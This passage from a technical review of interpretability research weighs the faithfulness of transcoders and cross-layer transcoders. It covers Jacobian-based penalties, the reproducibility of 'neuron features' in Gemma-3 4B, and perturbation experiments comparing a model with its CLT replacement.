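Computing the full matrices would take a great deal of compute, but one can estimate the penalty with much less by comparing the responses to random small changes. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. Olah stresses that the note is preliminary. A transcoder could also lower the penalty spuriously by learning barely active features with large weights. An exact match may not be desirable either, because a neuron that helps represent one concept also responds to others, which adds small effects to the Jacobian that a clean explanation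 should leave out.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies a similar comparison to real models. It identifies "neuron features", transcoder features whose encoder and decoder closely match a single neuron in the original model. In the late layers of Gemma-3 4B, these features account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

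Neuron features are also more reproducible. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 9% of the other features. In the last third of the layers, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested, but a large share of the nodes may still be the less reproducible kind.

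These results justify caution about features that match no neuron, but they don't show that such features are artefacts. A concept spread over many neurons would have no single neuron to match, and its Jacobian might be blurred in the way Olah describes. Transcoders also had features that fired on specific two-word phrases about 76% of the time, whereas individual neurons almost never did. But the comparison covers only single layers, so it cannot show how many cross-layer shortcuts are real.

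### Do the two models respond alike to a disturbance?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the test of a CLT's faithfulness as a comparison of outputs, which cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. But Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the internals of the original model and its CLT-based replacement respond to the same perturbation.

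One experiment ran the 18-layer model and its local replacement model on the same prompt, with attention frozen in both, and disturbed the activity at one token. Some trials changed an earlier feature, while others added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream. At each later layer, the experiment compared the two models' changes from their undisturbed activity.

The cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the disturbance came with a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the two figures fit together. If two changes have the same size and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference between them, relative to the size of one, is

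$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The replacement model therefore gets the direction of the change roughly right one layer later, but a substantial part of its response is wrong. A more detailed breakdown gives about 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest CLT, depending on the layer and the type of disturbance.

As the discrepancies compound across layers, errors in the size of the change become more severe than errors in its direction, possibly because the replacement model keeps its normalisation fixed while the original can adjust. Larger CLTs did worse on size and slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the model's normal activity better. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a CLT uses the same mechanism as the model.

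The test doesn't show that CLTs are less faithful than per-layer transcoders overall. The two had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest ones errors built up slightly faster over several layers. The test cannot detect errors in how a disturbance changes attention, because attention was frozen in both models. The graph's predictions are most reliable within a few layers of a disturbance, so the safest way to check a claim about a long chain of features is to test the intermediate steps one by one in the original model.
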